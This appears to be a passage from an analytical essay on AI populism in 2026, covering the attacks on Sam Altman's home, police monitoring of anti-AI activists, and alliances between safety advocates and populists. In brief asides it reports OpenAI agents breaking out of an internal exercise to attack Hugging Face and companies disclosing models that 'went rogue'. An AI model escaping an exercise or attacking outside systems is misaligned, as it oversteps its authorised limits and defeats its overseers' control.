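Four days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) identifies the accused as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The authorities allege that less than an hour after the fire, he beat on the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The federal complaint alleges that he had traveled to California to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home*. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

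On 12 April gunfire struck Altman's home. Police arrested two people, but ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) said it was unclear whether they had meant to hit the house, and the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) reported that police had not mentioned a motive.

Only Moreno-Gama's alleged motives have come out in any detail, and they do not match the populist program very well. The document police found on him warned of "our impending extinction" from AI, a fear shared by safety advocates and several AI executives that has nothing to do with electricity bills. There was also hostility to the people at the top. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the document listed names and addresses of apparent AI executives and investors, and that Moreno-Gama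 had written online about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the judge set a preliminary hearing for August. It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. In *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell (2026) reported in June that police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf.

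Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, though he had used both groups' online forums (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI found about 34 messages from him, none of them an explicit call to violence. On Stop AI's forum he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting after he was told it would.

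Elsewhere online, Roytburg found mostly supportive comments on Instagram and TikTok, such as "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG". The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) surveyed anti-AI posts more systematically and described the support as limited but notable, and much smaller than the support for Mangione. People who comment on such posts are not representative of the country. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), a poll of 504 adults that May, 86% said it was unacceptable to assault someone for a political cause they agreed with, and about 7% said it was acceptable. Even 7% of American adults is a lot of people, although some respondents in any poll answer carelessly.

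### Did the rhetoric cause the violence?

Supporters of the industry quickly blamed its critics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, who wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, asked the nation to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without saying whose. Gallatin judged that stoking fears of AI had so far been worse than the technology itself.

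Others replied to Krishnan that AI executives had issued the same warnings of disaster. The reply is good up to a point, because anyone who blames Moreno-Gama's alleged crime on talk of extinction has to count Altman among those who talked about it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that certain criticisms of AI were "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, though he took a kinder view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

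No study shows that a political speech caused any of these attacks. The attack on Gibson's house most suggests a link, because the note named what populists campaign against, but the gunman is unknown and may never have heard a speech by Sanders or Hawley. Violence against technology also predates their campaigns. GNET, a research network on extremism, points to the Vulkangruppe, which sabotaged Tesla in Germany in 2024 and blacked out part of Berlin in early 2026. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for a large movement to produce a radical flank.

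We can still judge language without proving what it caused. Sanders and Hawley ask their audiences for votes and bills, while Miller called for a holy war on "traitors". Even if he meant this figuratively, he was telling listeners that their opponents are enemies who deserve punishment. Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the safety community for the attacks but accepted that people can misread arguments about very high stakes as justifying extreme acts. He wanted advocates to work continuously to prevent that.

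Local officials have the most reason for concern, since they lack the guards a chief executive can hire. In one year, the Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against them over AI policy or data centers. The Soufan Center found some of the most threatening language in disputes over where to build them. Accuracy matters more in these disputes than in a quarrel with Elon Musk, because a campaigner who exaggerates a data center's water use is directing anger at a councilor whose address is easy to find.

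### "Anti-tech extremism"

Police began watching opponents of data centers before anyone shot at Gibson's door. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, published a December 2025 bulletin from an intelligence center in the Philadelphia police department. It warned that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centers, but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to do so in the area. It cited as evidence a post by someone who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to the fictional revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the bulletin said that opposition might take the form of vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity".

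The practice is national. Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* summarizes a report by Wired, which obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centers. In one, a New York bureau warned that AI might fuel "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and anti-technology violence within five years. Tom's Hardware notes that the documents appear to group different ideologies and worries, and even online trolling, into one category. Officers also reported critical remarks at council and school-board meetings and flagged a nonprofit's video about the harms of data centers, according to heise online's *Internal documents*.

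Jacobin argues that the label "anti-tech extremism" is a shortcut to silencing critics, because it turns separate complaints about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power into a single threat. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that these were "legitimate, popular political concerns". The April attacks show that the danger was real, and police should follow up specific threats to burn a building. But a remark at a school-board meeting doesn't help an investigator identify who might fire a gun, and residents who learn that the police keep notes on such remarks may stay at home.

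## Are these appeals hostile to experts, and to which experts?

Critics accuse AI populists of hostility to expertise as well as demagoguery. These are separate charges, since a politician can quote scientists accurately and still mislead people about billionaires. The charge of hostility to expertise is mostly unfounded. Bernie Sanders relies heavily on AI researchers, and some of them have endorsed his ban on superintelligence. But many AI safety experts work for the companies he attacks or depend on money made in technology, so attacks on the technology elite can easily include them.

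### Science-related populism

Mede and Schäfer (2020), in *Science-related populism*, gave hostility to experts a more exact meaning. They kept the virtuous people of Mudde's definition but replaced the political elite with an academic one. Science-related populists believe that this academic elite has wrongly taken two kinds of authority from ordinary people:

- **Decision-making sovereignty** is the authority to decide what gets researched, by whom and with what money. Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, claimed it for taxpayers when he said that legitimate research must bring them an immediate return.
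- **Truth-speaking sovereignty** is the authority to say what counts as true. A Canadian radio talk show claimed it for its audience by treating firsthand experience as more reliable than academic studies.

Many criticisms of science involve neither claim. Mede and Schäfer exclude ethical worries about biotechnology, religious objections to particular fields, and studies that companies commission to cast doubt on smoking research. Josh Hawley's religious case against transhumanism would therefore not count under their definition.

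Some people who attack scientists still accept science. Mede and Schäfer describe Finnish right-wing websites whose users thought immigration researchers were too corrupt to apply scientific methods properly. These users looked for other authorities who would follow the same rules honestly. The Canadian talk show rejected the methods themselves. An honest study might persuade the Finnish users, but it would be unlikely to persuade someone who values common sense over studies.

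### Trust in scientists

Most people trust scientists, but they trust scientists' ability more than their motives. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country had low trust overall. While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, only 57% thought most of them were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

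People with science-related populist attitudes trusted scientists less, but this result may not hold up. Yang and Ma (2026) reanalyzed the data in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, adjusting for the possibility that people in different countries understand the same questions differently. After the adjustment, the link almost vanished, with a coefficient of 0.003.

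Their adjustment worked only for competence and openness, two of the four parts of trust. They had to leave out benevolence and integrity, which populists would probably doubt most. Their result is a reason to doubt that populists around the world think scientists are incompetent, but whether populists think scientists are corrupt is still an open question.

The link looks stronger in the United States. Hubner, Della and Hart (2025), in *To Fund or Not to Fund?*, asked 500 Americans about four federal science agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and the Environmental Protection Agency. Science-related populism predicted distrust of all four better than conservatism did. If the same is true of an agency that tests AI models, spreading this kind of populism would make safety regulation harder to carry out. But the survey took place in February 2025, just as Trump was cutting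 these agencies, and it can't show whether populism causes the distrust.

Americans view AI scientists more negatively than they view climate scientists or scientists in general, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, mainly because they believe AI scientists' work has unintended consequences. A person can doubt AI scientists' prudence in this way and still think they know their subject very well. These views were less partisan than views of climate science and did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025.

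### Whom the populists quote

Researchers measure science-related populism with a questionnaire covering four attitudes: a good opinion of ordinary people, a bad opinion of scientists, and a demand for each of the two kinds of sovereignty. In principle, a person has to hold all four to count as a science-related populist.

Sanders clearly thinks well of ordinary people. His September bill, which would prohibit a whole line of AI development, also makes a version of the demand to decide what gets researched. But governments have long restricted dangerous research, and Sanders wants to take this decision from "Big Tech oligarchs", not from universities.

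Sanders shows little sign of the other two parts. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) describes a long statement in which he relied on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI. He also hosted American and Chinese AI scientists at the Capitol. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he held a briefing where experts addressed other senators the week before he introduced the bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill's advisory board would provide "independent scientific and technical advice", which suggests he does not hold experts in contempt.

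Sanders uses experts selectively. Researchers disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI, and he quotes mainly those who are alarmed. His staff used ChatGPT to estimate job losses, although economists publish such estimates. Elon Musk appears in his argument as both an expert and an oligarch. According to Kashmir Reader, Sanders complained that Congress had done nothing since 1,000 experts, including Musk, signed a warning letter in 2023. The data-center bill describes Musk as the richest of the oligarchs.

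Steve Bannon relies on researchers less directly. But he signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which would give scientists a say in when its proposed ban ends, and a science-related populist would be expected to refuse them that say.

Some of the rhetoric comes closer to science-related populism. Greg Casar appealed to common sense over study when he said working people "know in their gut" who will profit from AI, but his remark was about who gains, not what the technology can do. Bannon aimed his gibe about people "on the spectrum" at technical people as a type. Geoffrey Miller's attack on AI developers as traitors is harsher, but he is a professor himself. The mistaken claims about water don't fit the definition either, unless the campaigners making them say local experience should overrule the measurements.

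### The employees who endorsed the bill

Several current employees of AI companies publicly supported the superintelligence bill when Sanders and Casar introduced it (Betz, 2026, *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development*). Fortune quoted two of them, who gave different reasons.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This argument against gambling doesn't require a disaster to be likely, only possible, if the stakes are high enough. Someone who accepts it still has to explain why the possible benefits don't justify the risk.

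Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, made the much stronger claim that "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course. He said a ban would be an improvement for the foreseeable future. The case for a ban is easy to make if he is right about the odds, but many AI researchers think catastrophe is much less likely, and his job at an AI company doesn't show that he is right.

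Both quoted statements support the bill with only policy arguments and don't mention greed, oligarchs or the will of the people. The bill's sponsors also make populist arguments for it. The statements have some force as testimony because a ban would probably lower the value of the companies that employ the speakers, and AI companies often pay staff partly in shares.

Public endorsements of the bill are poor evidence of what AI workers in general think, since the people who make them are likely to be those who feel most strongly. By August, a larger group had made a milder request. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wanted the United States to support an international effort to pace AI development. Someone could want that and still oppose a ban that would begin in one country.

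### Why safety experts are exposed

An audience that has learned to distrust everyone paid by an AI company may see Cerón Uribe and Scholz as part of the problem. Other safety experts face the same suspicion because of their history, donors and friends.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The essay quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, who said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

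Much of the field's early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has long been one of its largest donors. Many prominent safety advocates still share donors with the movement and speak at its conferences. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

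Safety advocates also chose to work out of public view. They feared that publicity could start a race to build superintelligence, and they thought private meetings with policymakers would achieve more than public campaigns. This was a reasonable strategy for people who expected a few decisions by a few companies to matter enormously. But it meant that a small, well-connected group discussed the future of humanity without consulting the public, which is close to how populists describe an elite.

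In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's biggest mistakes, insularity was among the main complaints. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders have trouble knowing "how much to trust stated motivations" when those motivations lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Ngo isn't accusing colleagues of lying, but an outsider who sees a group gaining money and influence can't easily tell whether it wants them for safety or for their own sake.

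### The industry's version of the attack

The AI industry has turned this suspicion against its critics. Transformer reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that serves the company. He also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups.

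Andreessen, a billionaire, casts safety advocates as a hidden elite that manipulates the public. He can do this because populists, in Mudde's definition, assign people to the elite for their values rather than their wealth. Andreessen is right that safety advocates have rich donors, but he is a major donor to Leading the Future, which had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026. Voters have no more control over that money than over the advocates' funds.

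Sacks's charge is more specific, so it is easier to test. A company that wants to burden its smaller rivals would favor rules that are expensive for start-ups. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic more than it burdens start-ups. Anthropic may still gain from such laws in other ways, for example by winning customers who want a careful supplier.

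A similar suspicion exists on the left. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, cites a paper that treats AI safety as a community rather than a concept, and describes that community as "well-funded, well-connected". Chen agrees that AI should be safe, but he worries that politicians who adopt the word "safety" will settle for audits and reporting requirements and leave untouched the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

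Chen compares this with civil rights policy under Truman. Citing the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argues that a promise of "safety" from lawless violence led reformers to modernize the police instead of challenging violence the law allowed. The comparison is a useful warning that reforms can narrow, but it doesn't show that audits prevent stronger rules. Sanders's data-center bill, for example, combines safety review with wealth-sharing.

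### Anthropic and its critics

Populists give companies little credit for being safety-minded. In August 2026, Bernie Sanders (2026) addressed one letter to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg about how "your companies are losing control" of their technology. Amodei had asked for regulation more often than the other two, and his company, Anthropic, was funding candidates who supported it. Sanders judged the three companies by what they were building, and all three had disclosed that their models had gone rogue.

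In September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that Anthropic had done little to back up its promise to pause. That complaint treated the company's concern for safety as something outsiders can check, which is fairer than Hawley's guesses about what executives secretly believe.

Some safety advocates also oppose Anthropic's part in the AI race. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco office to demand that AI companies commit to a pause if the others do too. Transformer reports that the speakers included Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the field's best-known figures would be unlikely to speak at that protest if the whole field existed to help Anthropic capture regulation. But at most a couple of hundred people attended, so the protest is weak evidence of how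 many advocates distrust the company.

### Distrusting interests and rejecting expertise

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" because they distrusted companies with a stake in the results. Their bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, so they want different experts to do the same kind of work. If the government's scientists confirmed a company's results, the senators would have good reason to accept them.

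Mede and Schäfer give the example of Donald Trump, who rejected expertise when he suggested that his "natural instinct for science" was better than scientific evidence. Having a new, independent laboratory repeat the research could not have satisfied him, because he was not objecting to who had done it. A populist who said that ordinary people could sense whether an AI model was safe, and that testing it was a waste of time, would make the same mistake.

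The difference is harder to maintain when nearly everyone who understands a subject has some stake in it. Suppose a senator refuses to listen to anyone who has worked for an AI company, received money from a technology donor or done research with industry funding. There is a reason for each exclusion, but together they might leave the government with almost nobody able to test an advanced model. A more workable rule would let such people testify and test models if they disclosed their funding, sold their shares in AI companies and published enough of their methods for a rival team to repeat the tests, except for details that could help someone build a weapon.

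## Can AI safety advocates and populists work together?

AI safety advocates and populists worked together several times in 2026. They endorsed a joint declaration, shared a stage in Washington and set up a campaign group called Humans First. The group's alliance of left and right broke up about a month after its first meeting in New York. The advocates have researchers and donors but few followers, while the populists have large audiences but little technical knowledge. The advocates disagree among themselves about whether working with populists is worthwhile.

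### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, wants good safety policy but thinks a mass movement would make it harder to get. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, made this case in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and PauseAI's protests were attracting attention. His argument has five parts:

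1. Useful policy requests keep changing. Researchers do not yet know which rules would make AI safe, and the answer shifts as companies change how they build it. A movement needs a fixed demand, because its supporters tend to see a new one as a betrayal.
2. Progress is hard to see. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because deaths on the road told them what was working. Nobody can count a fall in the risk of extinction.
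3. Causes that sell better take the movement over. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. A movement has to recruit them to grow, and they will then decide what it wants.
4. Organised support looks manufactured. Politicians treat a few thousand angry callers as a sign of a much wider mood. They will stop doing so if they learn that a donor's staff recruited the callers.
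5. Experts take the blame for radicals. Any protest that goes wrong gives opponents a reason to dismiss the researchers too.

His main example was the Senate's vote against the state-law moratorium two months earlier. He thought Bannon's campaign had worked because senators believed the anger was spontaneous. PauseAI had also opposed the moratorium, but its role was too small for anyone to claim it had created the anger.

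Easing one of these worries can worsen another. A movement controlled by donors can stay on message but looks manufactured, while one driven by local anger looks genuine but may lose interest in superintelligence.

Leicht accepts some public campaigning. He recommends small groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists or workers, and he praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. If such a group makes a mistake, few people will hold it against safety researchers. But small groups can look manufactured too. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that some child-safety organizations left a coalition on children and AI in the spring of 2026 after they realized that OpenAI was paying for it.

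### The radical flank effect

The worry about experts and radicals is one half of what social scientists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme members change how outsiders treat its moderates. Suppose a senator is undecided about Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to test advanced AI. The effect would be positive if testing looked like a reasonable compromise next to Sanders's bill, which would send people to prison for building superintelligence. It would be negative if an opponent convinced the senator that testing is only the first step toward Sanders's ban and that the same people are behind both.

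According to Leicht, much research suggests that moderates can gain from radicals as long as the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety groups could meet this condition, because the same donors would probably pay for both the protests and the policy experts, and because a protest may be the only thing many people have heard about AI safety. He says the field's reputation had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud.

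The Center for AI Safety has had to create this kind of separation quickly. It hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production, to direct its public engagement. Transformer reported that the center parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. An organization would find it much harder to disown a movement it had founded and funded than to part with an employee.

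### The replies

Sherman also objected to Leicht's position in the comments under the essay. He argued on moral grounds that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who may talk about a risk to other people's children. He also argued, on practical grounds, that people believe their neighbors far more than they believe experts and that politicians do nothing without public pressure. Leicht replied that he welcomed anyone who wanted to join the debate and opposed only the strategic building of a movement, which he said nobody needed to do if the public was as ready as Sherman believed.

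The difference between a genuine movement and a manufactured one is a matter of degree, and paid organizing does not by itself make a movement manufactured. People who feel strongly about something still need someone to book a hall and tell them when to turn up, and unions have paid organizers to do this for more than a century.

Another reader doubted that movements need fixed demands. The reader pointed out that the coalition behind Brexit had re-formed less than a decade later around similar grievances and under the same leader, who said elites had thwarted the original plan. But the reader thought this strengthened Leicht's point, since goals that keep expanding rarely produce good policy.

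Alexander McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will shape the law. By August 2026 Leicht agreed that Congress would act, telling ChinaTalk that after the midterms both parties would feel they "absolutely have to do something". If a law is coming anyway, safety advocates can't keep the subject away from populists by staying out of politics. But they may not need a mass movement to influence the law, because they could also help draft it and testify about it.

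McCoy calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of one problem, which is that unaccountable billionaires want to concentrate power. He thinks people who fear extinction are describing the same problem from another angle. This makes the alliance between safety advocates and populists look more natural than it is, because a public laboratory run by civil servants could also lose control of an AI system.

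The 2026 essay in which McCoy appears adds that the insider strategy, in which a few well-connected experts quietly persuade officials, is "not working". It cites a poll by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. The essay concludes that the issue may need to be combined with other causes to get any attention.

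The claim that insiders have failed is roughly right about Congress, which has passed no safety law, but wrong about California and New York. It has also become less clearly true of the White House. In his ChinaTalk interview, Leicht said that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had become closely involved in AI policy because they were worried about cyberattacks. By his account, this happened because Anthropic's model Mythos proved so capable at hacking and because worried banks called the Treasury. Neither public pressure nor expert lobbying had brought it about.

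### Humans First

Humans First is the closest thing to a test of Leicht's argument, because a safety group set it up to start a movement. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the organization back to Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room*. Allen never believed that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings could mobilize people. In the summer of 2025 he began talks with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, two leaders of the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the Center lent it money. McCoy organized the left. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped arrange the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, organized the right.

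In March the group held a meeting in a Manhattan church and asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported an audience of close to 75. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared an article attacking the group, and his post got more than 21 million views. Elon Musk called the article "troubling".

The Dossier's article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement to sell censorship to conservatives. It was right about who had founded the group, and a Humans First organizer confirmed the incubation and the loan to reporters, but it offered little evidence of a plan for censorship. Its author, Jordan Schachtel, also advises Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's blessing that planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterms.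 Transformer also has a stake, and discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $10 million to the Center for AI Safety.

The left had different doubts. A reporter for Spitfire News saw nearly everyone in the church raise a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance. Yet Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require children to get a parent's permission to use companion chatbots, and enforcing it would probably mean checking adults' identity documents. The reporter also pointed out that the Trump administration would enforce any federal law the alliance managed to pass.

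A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organization led by Kremer. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). In Transformer's view, the accusations of astroturfing also played a significant role in the change. Allen left because he had wanted a nonpartisan group, and McCoy left after working on a separate organization for the left.

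Humans First then shifted its demands from testing to data centers. In May it wrote to Trump asking for mandatory testing, about as pure a safety demand as any populist has made. The order that Trump abandoned that month would only have let companies volunteer their models for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had signaled support for it, according to Fortune, but Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it. By July Humans First was organizing protests against data centers. In August it announced a bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt", with the message that residents were subsidizing wealthy corporations (Parks (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to cause trouble for Republicans in close races. In September Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*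 described Humans First only as an "anti-data center group on the right".

At one of the July protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Transformer's reporter found that the protesters knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives had hesitated to come because of the group's politics. The protesters had their own reasons to oppose the data center, which counts against the charge of astroturfing. But their turnout also suggests that Humans First was lending its name to an existing cause, not winning people over to AI safety. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) still repeated the astroturfing charge that month.

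Other advocates are trying the original idea again. *Announcing Humans in Control* describes a cross-partisan group that discusses jobs, data centers and child safety alongside catastrophic risks. The group plans to send volunteers to presidential primary events, where candidates may still be making up their minds.

### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

The Future of Life Institute chose a looser form of cooperation, in which people endorse the same principles without joining the same organization. It published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026, after a meeting in New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists 33 principles under five themes. One theme, "Avoiding Concentration of Power", covers the populists' complaint about billionaires, and another, "Keeping Humans in Charge", covers the safety advocates' fear of losing control. Supporters included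 the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the declaration as individuals.

In the Institute's polling, 83% of Americans agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI. Hardly anyone campaigns against that principle, so the result is little evidence of whether the signatories could agree on a bill. Some of the other principles are more demanding and would deny AI legal personhood, require labels showing people whether they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for certain egregious harms. Sanders's superintelligence bill and Hawley's bill with Chris Murphy also include criminal penalties, so left and right overlap on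 this point, though the declaration may not be the reason.

Ben Cumming, the Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". When the Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, several hundred people came to hear Sanders, Bannon and others, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Axios reported that the announced participants included Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher.

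Sanders and Bannon agreed about the oligarchs but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and other AI technology. Curi noted that Bannon wanted this done before Washington began regulating AI at home. The order matters to safety advocates because waiting until China is completely cut off could delay domestic rules for years.

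Sanders and Bannon are closer on chips than they sound in their speeches. Sanders's data-center bill would also stop chip exports to China, but would let them resume if China passed comparable laws. Bannon attaches no such condition. A treaty would need a way for each country to check on the other, which would be very hard to arrange if the United States had cut off all technical contact.

They also disagreed about who should act. The organizers had planned the day to convince Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), but Bannon again preferred that Trump issue an executive order, which the next president could revoke. Sanders wants Congress to pass his bills, but his plan also depends on Trump because Congress cannot negotiate a treaty.

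### Marches and primaries

The San Francisco protest of 21 March 2026 avoided most of these disagreements by asking only for a conditional pause. Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, told Understanding AI that he had wanted a request Anthropic's own employees could support, rather than the largest possible protest. In September 2025 he had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office with a similar demand. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis if he would advocate a pause that every other company joined, and Hassabis replied, "I think so."

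The mass movement that Leicht warned against hardly exists yet. About 200 people came to the San Francisco protest, making it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier ones had drawn about 25. By contrast, hundreds of people had come to a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* criticizes major safety organizations because almost none has tried activism or coalition-building, and reports that only a little over 1,000 people had promised to join a march on Washington.

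Joint marches have been awkward. On 28 February PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He felt that he was supporting a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. That is one person's reaction. On the other side, the technology writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was alienating some people on the labor left.

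Elections divide the two camps more sharply, because a primary voter can pick only one candidate. In North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the sitting Democrat, Valerie Foushee. A super PAC led by Brad Carson, a prominent safety advocate, supported Foushee, who won narrowly in March. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez, and went on to win the seat.

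These contests leave resentment. One reader of Transformer commented that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" for helping to defeat Allam. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. Shakir's complaint is that the experts are too moderate, whereas Leicht expected a populist movement to embarrass moderate experts by being too radical.

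### What would a coalition pause?

Even people who want a "pause" may want to pause different things. Leicht told ChinaTalk that workers who fear for their jobs mainly want companies to stop deploying AI. Safety advocates mainly want companies to stop developing more dangerous systems.

A law that forbade companies to replace office staff with AI agents might satisfy a union. But AI companies could still run thousands of the same agents internally to design better models, and a safety advocate might think the law had made the world more dangerous because outsiders would see less of what the models could do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of an internal exercise, not a commercial product.

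So far Sanders has sought more than the weaker kind of pause. His superintelligence bill would stop work on advanced models, including those a company never releases. But Leicht doubts that any government would accept an indefinite halt to development, because he thinks it would crash the stock market. He considers a modest, coordinated slowdown more realistic, and he thinks a broad populist coalition could form behind limits on data centers. Those limits would give safety advocates much less than the Sanders bill would.

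### Leicht's predictions after a year

| Prediction | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A movement's requests go out of date | Partly true |
| Supporters cannot see progress | Cannot yet be judged |
| Other causes take over | True of Humans First, not of Sanders |
| Organised support looks manufactured | True, though the political cost is uncertain |
| Experts take the blame for radicals | True of the blame; the damage cannot yet be judged |

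In 2025, Leicht cited a threshold of 10^25 computing operations as a demand that had already become unworkable. A year later, Sanders and Casar put the same threshold in their bill. But Leicht was wrong to think that a movement cannot easily change its demands. Between March and July, Humans First shifted its focus from campaign donations to model testing to data centers, and Allen left because of its partisanship, not its new aims. The problem is that Humans First changed its demands to suit its audience rather than to reflect the research.

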